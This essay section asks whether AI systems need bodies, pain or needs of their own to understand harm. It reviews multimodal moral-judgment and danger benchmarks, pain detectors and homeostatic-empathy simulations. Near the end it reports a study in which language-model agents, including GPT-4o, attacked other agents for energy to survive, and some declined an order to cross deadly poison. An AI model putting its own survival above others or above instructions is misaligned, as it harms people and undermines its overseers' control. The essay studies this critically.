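A good test of what pictures add would use cases in which the picture changes how people judge an action. Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) built one, *MM-SCALE*, which pairs 8,444 pictures with 21,977 written actions. Three people rated how acceptable each action was, from 1 to 5, and said whether they had relied on the text, the picture or both. They reported relying at least partly on the picture for about 82% of the actions.

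In one case, someone who feels overheated accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. The words alone might suggest a risk that the water is drugged, but the picture shows an overheated person, a concerned older adult and a public place in daylight. People rated accepting the water as neutral. They rated pressuring someone to drink from an opened bottle as worse, a judgment they could make from the words alone.

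The researchers checked whether models ranked two actions for the same picture in the same order as people did, using only pairs whose average human ratings differed by at least one point. The six models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 53% and 62%, where chance is 50%. A single human rater agreed with the other two raters' order about 72% of the time, so the task is difficult for people too, but the models did clearly worse.

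The models' explanations suggest why. Where people had relied on the picture, 54% to 79% of the explanations, depending on the model, relied on the text alone or had no clear basis. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, although it almost never invented visual details. When the researchers replaced pictures with a grey patch and asked again, the rating often stayed the same, even if the model's explanation had seemed to depend on the picture.

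A second model judged what each explanation depended on, and its judgments matched those of human checkers only 71.5% of the time, so those percentages are rough. The grey-patch test also measures whether the rating changes, so it doesn't rely on that model's judgment alone. Together, the results suggest that a model may describe a picture accurately and still base its verdict on the words. If the ward record described the vest as a comfort device, such a model might mention that the man is straining against the straps and approve the vest anyway.

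This counts against the reply from cameras for current models, but not in principle. People in the study drew on what they saw, and the models could see most of it too. The models may need training that rewards them for changing their verdicts in response to pictures.

### Seeing that someone is in pain

The silent clips of injuries that Danziger's patients had trouble with would be a good test for vision-language models, but most of the closest evidence is about emotion in general.

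*Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* found that GPT-4o's ratings of emotional photographs closely match people's, as do its ratings of words. In *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025), Gemini's ratings of the emotions evoked by clips agreed with people's slightly more than groups of people agreed with one another.

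Results for longer stories are weaker. *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (2026) compared three models' ratings of three animated films with people's. The average correlation was 0.434 for how pleasant or unpleasant the events were, and 0.265 for how much the viewer had to work out what characters were thinking. The researchers shifted the timing of the ratings to get the best match, so these figures may be inflated.

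None of these studies measures how much pain the person in the picture feels. A photograph of surgery may upset viewers even though the anaesthetised patient feels nothing, and a photograph of a man lying quietly in a soft vest may upset nobody even if he is in pain.

Engineers have also built systems to detect pain, often from faces. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* describes one that distinguished no pain from the strongest heat pain in a set of recordings with 73.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This was a good result in 2022 because the volunteers' pain was real rather than acted, but it is a low score for telling the two extremes apart.

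Such systems also do badly on new groups of people. *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning* reports that detectors trained on thousands of labelled examples can have an average error of 0.7 points or less on familiar data, but that the error rises to 2 points or more on a different dataset. The boundary claim predicts this kind of failure, but a more ordinary explanation is that the detectors learn quirks of one set of recordings, such as its lighting or camera angle, along with the signs of pain.

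A detector that relies on faces would have difficulty with the man in the vest, because the tube and its tape cover part of his face. Other sensors could help. *PainFormer* (2025) describes a pain-recognition model, pretrained on 10.9 million samples, that can use heart activity, muscle activity and sweating as well as video. Such sensors would give a system information about the patient's body that a nurse can't get by looking or by consulting her own body. Measuring a person's body may therefore be more useful for judging their pain than having a body, a point that people who argue for embodiment tend to overlook.

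A racing heart can mean pain, fear or fever, however, so the system would still have to interpret the signals.

### Tests of physical danger

Robot developers have a more immediate reason to test whether models understand harm. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, presents ASIMOV-2.0, a set of tests based partly on reports from about 100 US hospital emergency departments.

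One part consists of 319 written scenarios. In one scenario, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model chooses the most likely injury from a list and rates how severe it would be. It then judges whether an action, such as telling the grandmother at once, would reduce the risk, and how severe the injury would be afterwards.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were less reliable at judging what an action would change, with top scores of 74% for its effect on the risk and 66% for the severity of the injury after it. The vest case requires judging what an action would change, since the staff have to compare what happens to the man with and without the vest.

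Another part uses 287 short computer-generated videos, about a third of which show a realistic injury. All the model families did worse at recognizing risks in video than in text. The gap was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, but smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The videos show different events from the written scenarios, so some of the gap may come from the videos being harder cases. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro could also estimate to within 0.75 seconds the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury.

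The third part is about the robot's own limits. The model might be told, for example, that each of the robot's arms can lift 10 kilograms and that the robot can't lift anything over 20. It then has to point to the objects in a picture that the robot can safely handle. Models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, and the leading models had the most trouble with the shape and type of the robot's grippers.

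Jindal and colleagues reduced this kind of mistake without any physical trial and error, though it looks like one that comes from never having had a hand. They trained a robot-reasoning model on just 200 more examples, with a penalty for pointing at forbidden objects, and it then broke the limits less often than any of the major models. The data claim, or a simple lack of relevant training, explains the improvement better than the lack of a body does. The new examples came from the same process as the test, though, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of limit.

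The scores date from September 2025, and developers have since released newer models. Even high scores would be stronger evidence about burns, falls and poisoning than about the vest. Emergency departments record injuries that bring people to hospital, and writers have described most of those many times. Their records would probably not include a confused man who was unable to sit up for six hours.

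### A skin that pulls away

Cameras and arms don't give a robot anything like pain, but some engineers have built sensors that imitate part of it. In 2022, Fengyuan Liu, Ravinder Dahiya and colleagues at the University of Glasgow described an electronic skin for a robot hand. Pressure on the palm produces electrical signals, and circuits in the skin process them without relying on a central computer. If a jab exceeds a set threshold, the hand recoils.

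A reflex of this kind protects the hand, but it does much less than pain does. In people, circuits in the spinal cord can pull a hand off a hot stove before they feel anything. The pain that follows lasts, makes them look after the burn, and teaches them to be careful near stoves. They can also remember it when they see someone else reach for a hot stove. The robot hand's circuits can adapt to earlier jabs, but they aren't connected to a concept of harm that applies to anyone else.

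Engineers could try to build that connection. A robot might learn to predict its own recoil, as Byrnes's cringe predictor learns to predict a cringe, and the prediction might rise a little when the robot's camera shows a jab to a person's palm. The prediction would still be a poor guide to the vest, which is soft and might never press hard enough to cross the threshold.

### The argument that cameras and limbs aren't enough

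Kadambi and colleagues accept that robots can give language models external embodiment, but argue that cameras and arms don't supply internal embodiment. Sensors for joint angles and force come closer because they measure the robot's own body, but a joint angle doesn't represent a need the way hunger does.

Their best-known example is a point-light display, a picture of about a dozen dots placed at the joints of an otherwise invisible person. People readily see a human figure in it. When the researchers showed a still display to an early version of Gemini 2.0, it answered that the dots appeared to be a constellation. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*, links this mistake to moving dots, but the researchers used a still picture.

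Later versions of Gemini did much better on the upright picture. Turning it by 20 degrees still disrupted recognition in every model the researchers tested this way, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they report that models remain well below people on moving displays. The progress on the upright picture still poses a problem for the argument, because the newer models improved without acquiring a body.

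UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'* attributes people's success with the dot displays to a lifetime of bodily experience, but it also mentions that newborns can recognize them, which makes that explanation less convincing. A newborn has hardly any experience of moving around, so the ability may be largely inborn. Even if experience of movement does help, it is a form of external embodiment. The dot displays are therefore weak evidence that a model needs anything like hunger or fatigue.

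The argument from safety is more relevant to value concepts. Marco Iacoboni, one of the paper's senior authors, told UCLA Health that a system has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors or resist manipulation if its actions have no internal consequences for it. He and his coauthors argue that the body provides such consequences in people. A tired or uncertain nurse, for example, may notice her state and ask a colleague for a second opinion.

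But bodies don't reliably make people cautious, since exhausted nurses make confident mistakes. Training can also penalize a model for overconfidence whether or not the model has internal needs. Iacoboni could answer that such training covers only the situations its designers thought of, while an internal state would affect the system's behaviour everywhere. That would help in new situations if the state responded to the right things.

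According to UCLA Health, the states that the researchers propose could include signals that track uncertainty, confidence and processing load. A text-only model could have such signals without a camera, a limb or anything that can be injured. If these signals were enough for human-like value concepts, those concepts would require self-monitoring rather than a body.

Such monitoring could still be useful on the ward. McNulty reports that the authors expect a system with internal states to delay answering or look for more information when a situation is ambiguous. It might ask a nurse to try on an unfamiliar vest before judging it. This would warn the system's overseers that its concept of harm might not apply as usual, though it wouldn't improve the concept itself.

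The paper, published in the journal *Neuron* on 1 April 2026, is a proposal. Kadambi and her coauthors did not build a language model with internal needs or compare one with a model that has only a camera. They do cite earlier experiments in which programmers gave needs to much simpler simulated agents and observed whether they began to help one another.

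## Simulated agents with needs of their own

The idea behind those experiments comes from *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), by the neuroscientist Kingson Man and the neurologist Antonio Damasio. They observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without saying whose goals they are. They propose that a machine should have its own goal of keeping itself intact and should pursue it through homeostasis, as animals do.

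### Machines that can be damaged

According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio suggest building robots from soft materials full of sensors, because a cut would do little harm to a metal robot. In a soft robot, a cut through the skin would endanger the parts underneath, and the robot could detect the damage and start a repair. Man and Damasio expect such a robot to invent its own ways of staying safe and to discover basic values in the process.

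Sensors alone wouldn't make anything matter to the robot. Edelman (2023), in *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI*, gives the example of a video game's on-screen health display, which the player can ignore because nothing happens to him when it reaches zero. If engineers connected the display to his vital organs, losing points would hurt him. In Edelman's view, a system feels the loss of a resource only if the loss affects the whole system in a way it can't ignore.

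A robot that protects itself isn't necessarily kind. Man and Damasio add a second rule, that it should feel empathy. Science News quotes their claim that an "obligatory link" between the robot's feelings and those of others would make it behave ethically.

Both men also contributed to *Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023), which argues that cognitive empathy without vulnerability would produce sociopathic machines. Crable explains the reasoning in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* Human sociopaths can learn to respond to emotions they don't share, but this hardly stops them from hurting people. A language model trained to sound sympathetic is similar, except that it also lacks the sociopath's fear for himself. Damasio wants a machine to plan "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself."

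One weakness of the comparison with sociopaths is that a swindler hurts people because he wants their money, while a machine without needs has no such motive, though it may still hurt someone while carrying out instructions. Damasio can accept that psychopathic offenders are vulnerable and still don't care about others, because he thinks caring also requires a link to other people's feelings. But then he needs evidence that vulnerability adds something to that link.

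The proposal also requires some prior knowledge of harm. Crable describes a machine with internal variables that represent its health, which undesired actions would unbalance and good actions would stabilize. On the ward, the machine would have to classify tightening the vest as an undesired action before its own health could suffer. It would then have a reason to avoid whatever it classified as harm, but its classifications could be as wrong as before.

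### A classifier that depends on what it sees

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) argue in *Need is All You Need* that vulnerability can improve judgment as well as motivation. They built a small neural network that sorts pictures of either handwritten digits or clothing into ten classes. They compare it to someone who has to tell cups of coffee from cups of beer while drinking from them to regulate his alertness.

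The network's stake is its learning rate, which sets how much its parameters change after each error. A network with a very low rate adapts slowly, while one with a very high rate can lose what earlier pictures taught it. In their example settings, the rate starts at 0.005 and changes in steps of 0.0005. For digits, the procedure works as follows:

1. The network labels each picture. At every hundredth picture, it can "ingest" the digit or reject it.
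2. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowers the learning rate by one step, and ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raises it by one step.
3. The program trains one simulated copy of the network on recent pictures at the changed rate and another at the current rate.
4. If the copy with the changed rate classifies those pictures more accurately, the network ingests the digit. Otherwise, it keeps its current rate.

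The researchers then made the labels unreliable by swapping those of two randomly chosen classes from time to time. For example, every picture of a zero could now count as a "nine" and every nine as a "zero".

With no swaps, a network with a constant learning rate was the most accurate. The needy network was only slightly less accurate with up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 pictures, the constant-rate network did little better than guessing, while the needy network kept improving. The needy network also did best on average when periods with few or no swaps alternated with periods of frequent swaps, although it was slow to lower its learning rate after the frequent swaps ended.

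These results show that adjusting the learning rate helps when labels change often, but not that stakes help, because the needy network was compared only with networks whose rates were constant or changed randomly. A program could try a higher and a lower rate after every 100 pictures and keep whichever worked best, regardless of the digit it had just seen. It would probably do at least as well as the needy network because it would have more options at each step, even though nothing it saw could harm it. A network with a constant rate might also have coped if the researchers had set that rate to the level at which the needy network's rate settled.

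Man and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their network with Adam, a widely used method that adjusts the size of learning steps automatically. They argue that such methods rely on information from earlier errors, which is out of date once the labels change. This may be a good reason to expect Adam to perform poorly, but it doesn't apply to a program that tries two learning rates on recent pictures.

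The comparison with mistaking beer for coffee also overstates the danger to the network. In the researchers' pseudocode, a digit's effect depends on the label the network gives it, not on its true label. If the network reads a nine as a zero, its learning rate goes down, exactly as it would for a zero, and the simulated copy has already tested that change. Misreading a digit therefore doesn't lead the network to mispredict the effect, although the researchers say it can.

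Label swaps also differ from new moral cases. A swap changes the correct answers for familiar pictures, and the program keeps supplying the new ones. The restraint vest is a new object to which an unchanged concept of harm must be applied, and nobody supplies the answer. The researchers point out that their network never has to learn from unfamiliar pictures.

A change in hospital policy would be a closer parallel. Suppose a hospital used to record tying down confused patients as care and now records it as harm. A system that adjusted its learning rate might adopt the new standard sooner. But it would adopt a worse standard just as quickly, because it adapts to whatever labels it receives.

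### Sharing food with a hungry partner

Yoshida and Man (2025) tested the caring claim more directly in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. They drew inspiration from brown capuchin monkeys, which sometimes share food through a mesh with a monkey that has none. In their simulation, an agent called the Possessor controls the food, and another called the Partner can only wait.

Each agent is either fed or hungry. At every step, the Possessor either eats, which makes it fed, or passes the food, which makes the Partner fed. A fed agent that gets no food has a 0.1 chance of becoming hungry, and a hungry agent stays hungry until it gets food. The round ends if either agent goes hungry for ten steps in a row.

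The Possessor is a reinforcement learning agent rewarded for any reduction in its "drive", a measure of how far it is from its preferred state. The researchers gave being fed a desirability of 0.95 and being hungry a desirability of 0.05, and defined the drive as the negative natural logarithm of the desirability. The drive is −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 when the Possessor is fed and −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00 when it is hungry.

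The researchers compared four conditions. In two of them, they coupled the agents by adding half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own.

| Condition | Possessor observes the Partner's state | Partner's drive affects the Possessor's | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | yes | no | rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | no | yes | passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it |
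| Full empathy | yes | yes | passed food mainly when the Partner was hungry |

Only the coupled agents kept both themselves and their Partners fed for long. Observing the Partner's hunger made no difference by itself. Yoshida and Man (2024) explain why in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, an earlier version of the work. A Possessor with only its own drive should always eat, because passing the food always leaves it at risk of hunger, while eating never does.

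### How much coupling makes sharing pay

Yoshida and Man used a coupling weight of 0.5 throughout, but their numbers also show roughly how small the weight could be. Suppose the Possessor is fed, the Partner is hungry and the weight is *w*. Looking one step ahead, the Possessor has two options:

- If it eats, it stays fed and the Partner stays hungry. Its total drive is 0.05 + 3.00*w*.
- If it passes the food, the Partner becomes fed, but the Possessor has a 0.1 chance of becoming hungry. Its own expected drive is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00 ≈ 0.35, so the total is 0.35 + 0.05*w*.

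Passing is better than eating when 0.35 + 0.05*w* is less than 0.05 + 3.00*w*, which is true once *w* exceeds about 0.1. At the weight of 0.5 that the researchers chose, eating leaves a total drive of about 1.55 and passing leaves about 0.37.

The same calculation gives a different threshold for each combination of states.

| Possessor | Partner | Passing is better once the weight exceeds |
|---|---|---|
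| fed | hungry | 0.1 |
| fed | fed | 1 |
| hungry | hungry | 1 |
| hungry | fed | 10 |

At a weight of 0.5, then, the Possessor should share only when it is fed and the Partner is hungry. The agents with full empathy learned something close to this, although they learned to reduce their drive over many steps rather than one.

The arithmetic also explains why the agents with affective empathy alone gave away too much food. A fed Possessor that can't observe its Partner should pass the food once the chance that the Partner is hungry exceeds about 11%. That chance is already 19% after the Partner has gone two steps without food. The Possessor therefore does help a hungry Partner, but much of the food it passes goes to a Partner that isn't hungry.

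### Two larger worlds

Yoshida and Man repeated the experiment in two more complicated worlds. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions to a trapped Partner. In the other, both agents moved around an open field, and each had a small chance of injury at every step. An injured agent couldn't move until the other brought it food. In both worlds, only coupled agents learned to help.

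The field is the more informative of the two because either agent could be the next to need rescue. Both would have benefited from a habit of rescuing each other, but uncoupled agents didn't learn one. So even shared vulnerability wasn't enough to produce that habit, at least with this learning method.

The field is also the only world that clearly fits the researchers' definition of vulnerability, in which damage makes it harder for an agent to look after itself. In the original game, hunger doesn't make it harder for a Possessor to eat.

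### Where the agents' care came from

The helpful agents helped because their designers had made each agent's own drive depend on its Partner's. Having needs of their own did not make agents care about their Partners. The agent with only cognitive empathy, which was the most like a sociopath, had a need of its own and could detect that its Partner was hungry, but it ate the food anyway.

The experiment did not test a Possessor that never got hungry and whose only drive was the Partner's. Under the game's rules, such an agent would do best by passing the food at every step, and its Partner would never go hungry again. In this game, the Possessor's own need only gives it a reason to keep the food.

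Evolution may have produced a similar connection in animals. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* notes that affective empathy appears early in life and also exists in rodents and birds. Engineers have tried to copy more of the biology. *Artificial consciousness*, a review, describes a robot design in which Minoru Asada also builds in the connection, by combining a simulated pain system with a simulated mirror neuron system so that the robot can share another's distress.

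Man and Damasio could reply that programmers can write another agent's hunger into a formula only because the simulation records exactly how hungry that agent is. A nurse has to infer a patient's state from how he looks and behaves, and she may have learned to do this through having a body herself.

Yoshida and Man also tested this idea. In their simulation, a fixed network converted each agent's energy into an "expression", a set of five numbers that the other agent could observe. The Possessor had access to both its own energy and its own expression, so it could learn to infer energy from expression. It then applied this inference to the Partner's expression, and the resulting estimate of the Partner's drive counted towards the Possessor's own drive.

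In the row of five positions, rounds lasted an average of 2,812 steps when agents used these estimates both as information and as part of their drive. When the researchers left the decoder untrained, the average fell to 1,182. Agents with cognitive empathy alone averaged between 295 and 368 steps. A Partner that started at the ideal energy level and never ate would last about 333 steps, so these agents apparently let it starve.

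This is the best evidence in these simulations that having internal states can help an agent understand someone else. The Possessor learned to recognize another agent's need from its own case, without anyone labelling the other's expressions. But even agents with an untrained decoder kept their Partners alive much longer than agents with cognitive empathy alone, which weakens the evidence somewhat. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and say they need further experiments to explain it.

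The method also depended on both agents expressing their states in exactly the same way. If a hungry Partner looked the way the Possessor looks when fed, the Possessor would withhold food when the Partner most needed it. Yoshida and Man justify the assumption by pointing out that animals of the same species express emotion in similar ways.

The result therefore supports the importance of having a similar body, rather than a body of any kind. An emulated nurse would have learned what a grimace means while she had a human face and human pains. A soft robot that monitors its own cuts and battery charge could learn to read other robots of its kind, but it could learn little about a full bladder from its own states. An agent could also learn from people's expressions paired with their reports of how they feel, as some pain detectors do. This would require a great deal of data, but the agent could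 do it without having needs of its own.

Coupling can also go wrong if it depends on how someone looks. The restraint vest loosens when the man lies still, so he may learn to stop struggling. A machine that mistook stillness for calm would then estimate his distress as low, and might favour the vest over a gentler alternative that left him free to protest. The Possessor could not make this mistake, because it could change its Partner's expression only by feeding the Partner.

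The experiment doesn't test fairness, because it has only one Partner. On a hospital ward, a machine that only added up the distress it detected might neglect patients who suffer quietly in favor of those who cry out.

### Would such machines put themselves first?

One objection to building machines with needs is that they may protect themselves at people's expense. Man and colleagues raise this objection themselves and suggest that empathy would prevent the problem. The thresholds above show that this depends on the strength of the coupling. At a weight of 0.5, a hungry Possessor feeds itself before a hungry Partner. It would feed the Partner first only if the weight were above 1, and above 10 it would go hungry to feed a Partner that had already eaten.

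Language models may act to preserve themselves even without built-in needs. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed eight language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a simulation of agents competing for resources. The agents used energy at every step and died when it ran out. They could collect food, share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The agents received these rules but no instruction to survive.

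In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in half. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

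In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when there was a safe path. When the only route crossed poison that the instructions described as deadly, it complied in a third of trials.

These figures are rough and may come from only six trials per condition, since every rate is a multiple of one sixth. An agent that refused to cross the poison may also have done so because it concluded that it would die before reaching the treasure. Masumori and Ikegami say that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the two-agent test and always obeyed the order to cross the poison.

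Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned to reason about survival from human writing. If so, a system without built-in needs may still protect itself. But adding a sentence to the instructions can change the behaviour of a model that imitates self-preservation, as it did with GPT-4o. A drive built into how a system learns might be harder to change this way, so the objection still counts against built-in needs.

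Masumori and Ikegami see an opportunity here, suggesting that if AI agents need resources and support from society, survival pressure could give them a reason to cooperate. This might work between parties that can help or hurt each other, but it offers little to the man in the vest. He can't speak, pay or retaliate, so his treatment depends on someone caring about him even when it brings no advantage.

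### Could the machines suffer?

A different objection is that the machines themselves might suffer. In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He argues that researchers could eventually make enormous numbers of conscious systems, and that nobody yet has a theory of consciousness or suffering good enough to calculate the risk. He thinks it is wrong to take an incalculable risk of so much suffering.

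Metzinger lists four conditions that a system must meet to suffer, so preventing any one of them would prevent suffering. The system must be conscious, and it must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. As Edelman explains the other two, it must be in a state that feels bad, and it must be unable to recognize its self-model as only a model. Nothing in the reports on the digit classifier or the Possessor suggests that either is conscious.

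The objection gets stronger as the proposal gets more ambitious. For Edelman, losing a resource hurts only if the system can't ignore the loss. Metzinger defines the experiences he wants to prevent as those a system would avoid if it had a choice. The feature that would give a system a real stake in a number is therefore close to the one that would make it suffer in a bad state. Metzinger also warns that companies may see commercial value in suffering if it motivates a system in a way the system can't switch off.

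One reply is that a conscious machine might learn well without suffering. In *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, Agarwal and Edelman (2020) look for a way to do this by changing how the system relates to its self-model. *Artificial consciousness* compares the states they have in mind to those of Buddhist meditation. But a system that could always detach itself from its distress might have less reason to act on it, rather like patients with pain asymbolia, who feel pain but don't try to escape it. In his later chapter, Edelman doubts that the approach would work and cites simulations in which agents did better with both good and bad moods than with good moods alone.

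Another reply, *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024), rejects the premise and argues that Metzinger's case for the ban rests on a category error. But anyone who answers the objection by denying that machines can suffer must also give up hope of giving them felt stakes. For someone who agrees with Véliz that a being without feelings can't value anything, that would defeat the purpose of building them.

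If machines like these could suffer, training might be the worst part, because they learn from failure. Yoshida and Man trained each agent in the row of five positions for a million steps. At about 350 steps per round, nearly 3,000 Partners starved in a single run with cognitive empathy alone.

Brain emulation doesn't avoid the problem. If any program can be conscious, an emulated nurse probably would be, and she would have a model of herself from the start. Her developers might give her a simulated stomach to maintain her understanding of hunger, but she would then be hungry whenever they failed to feed her.
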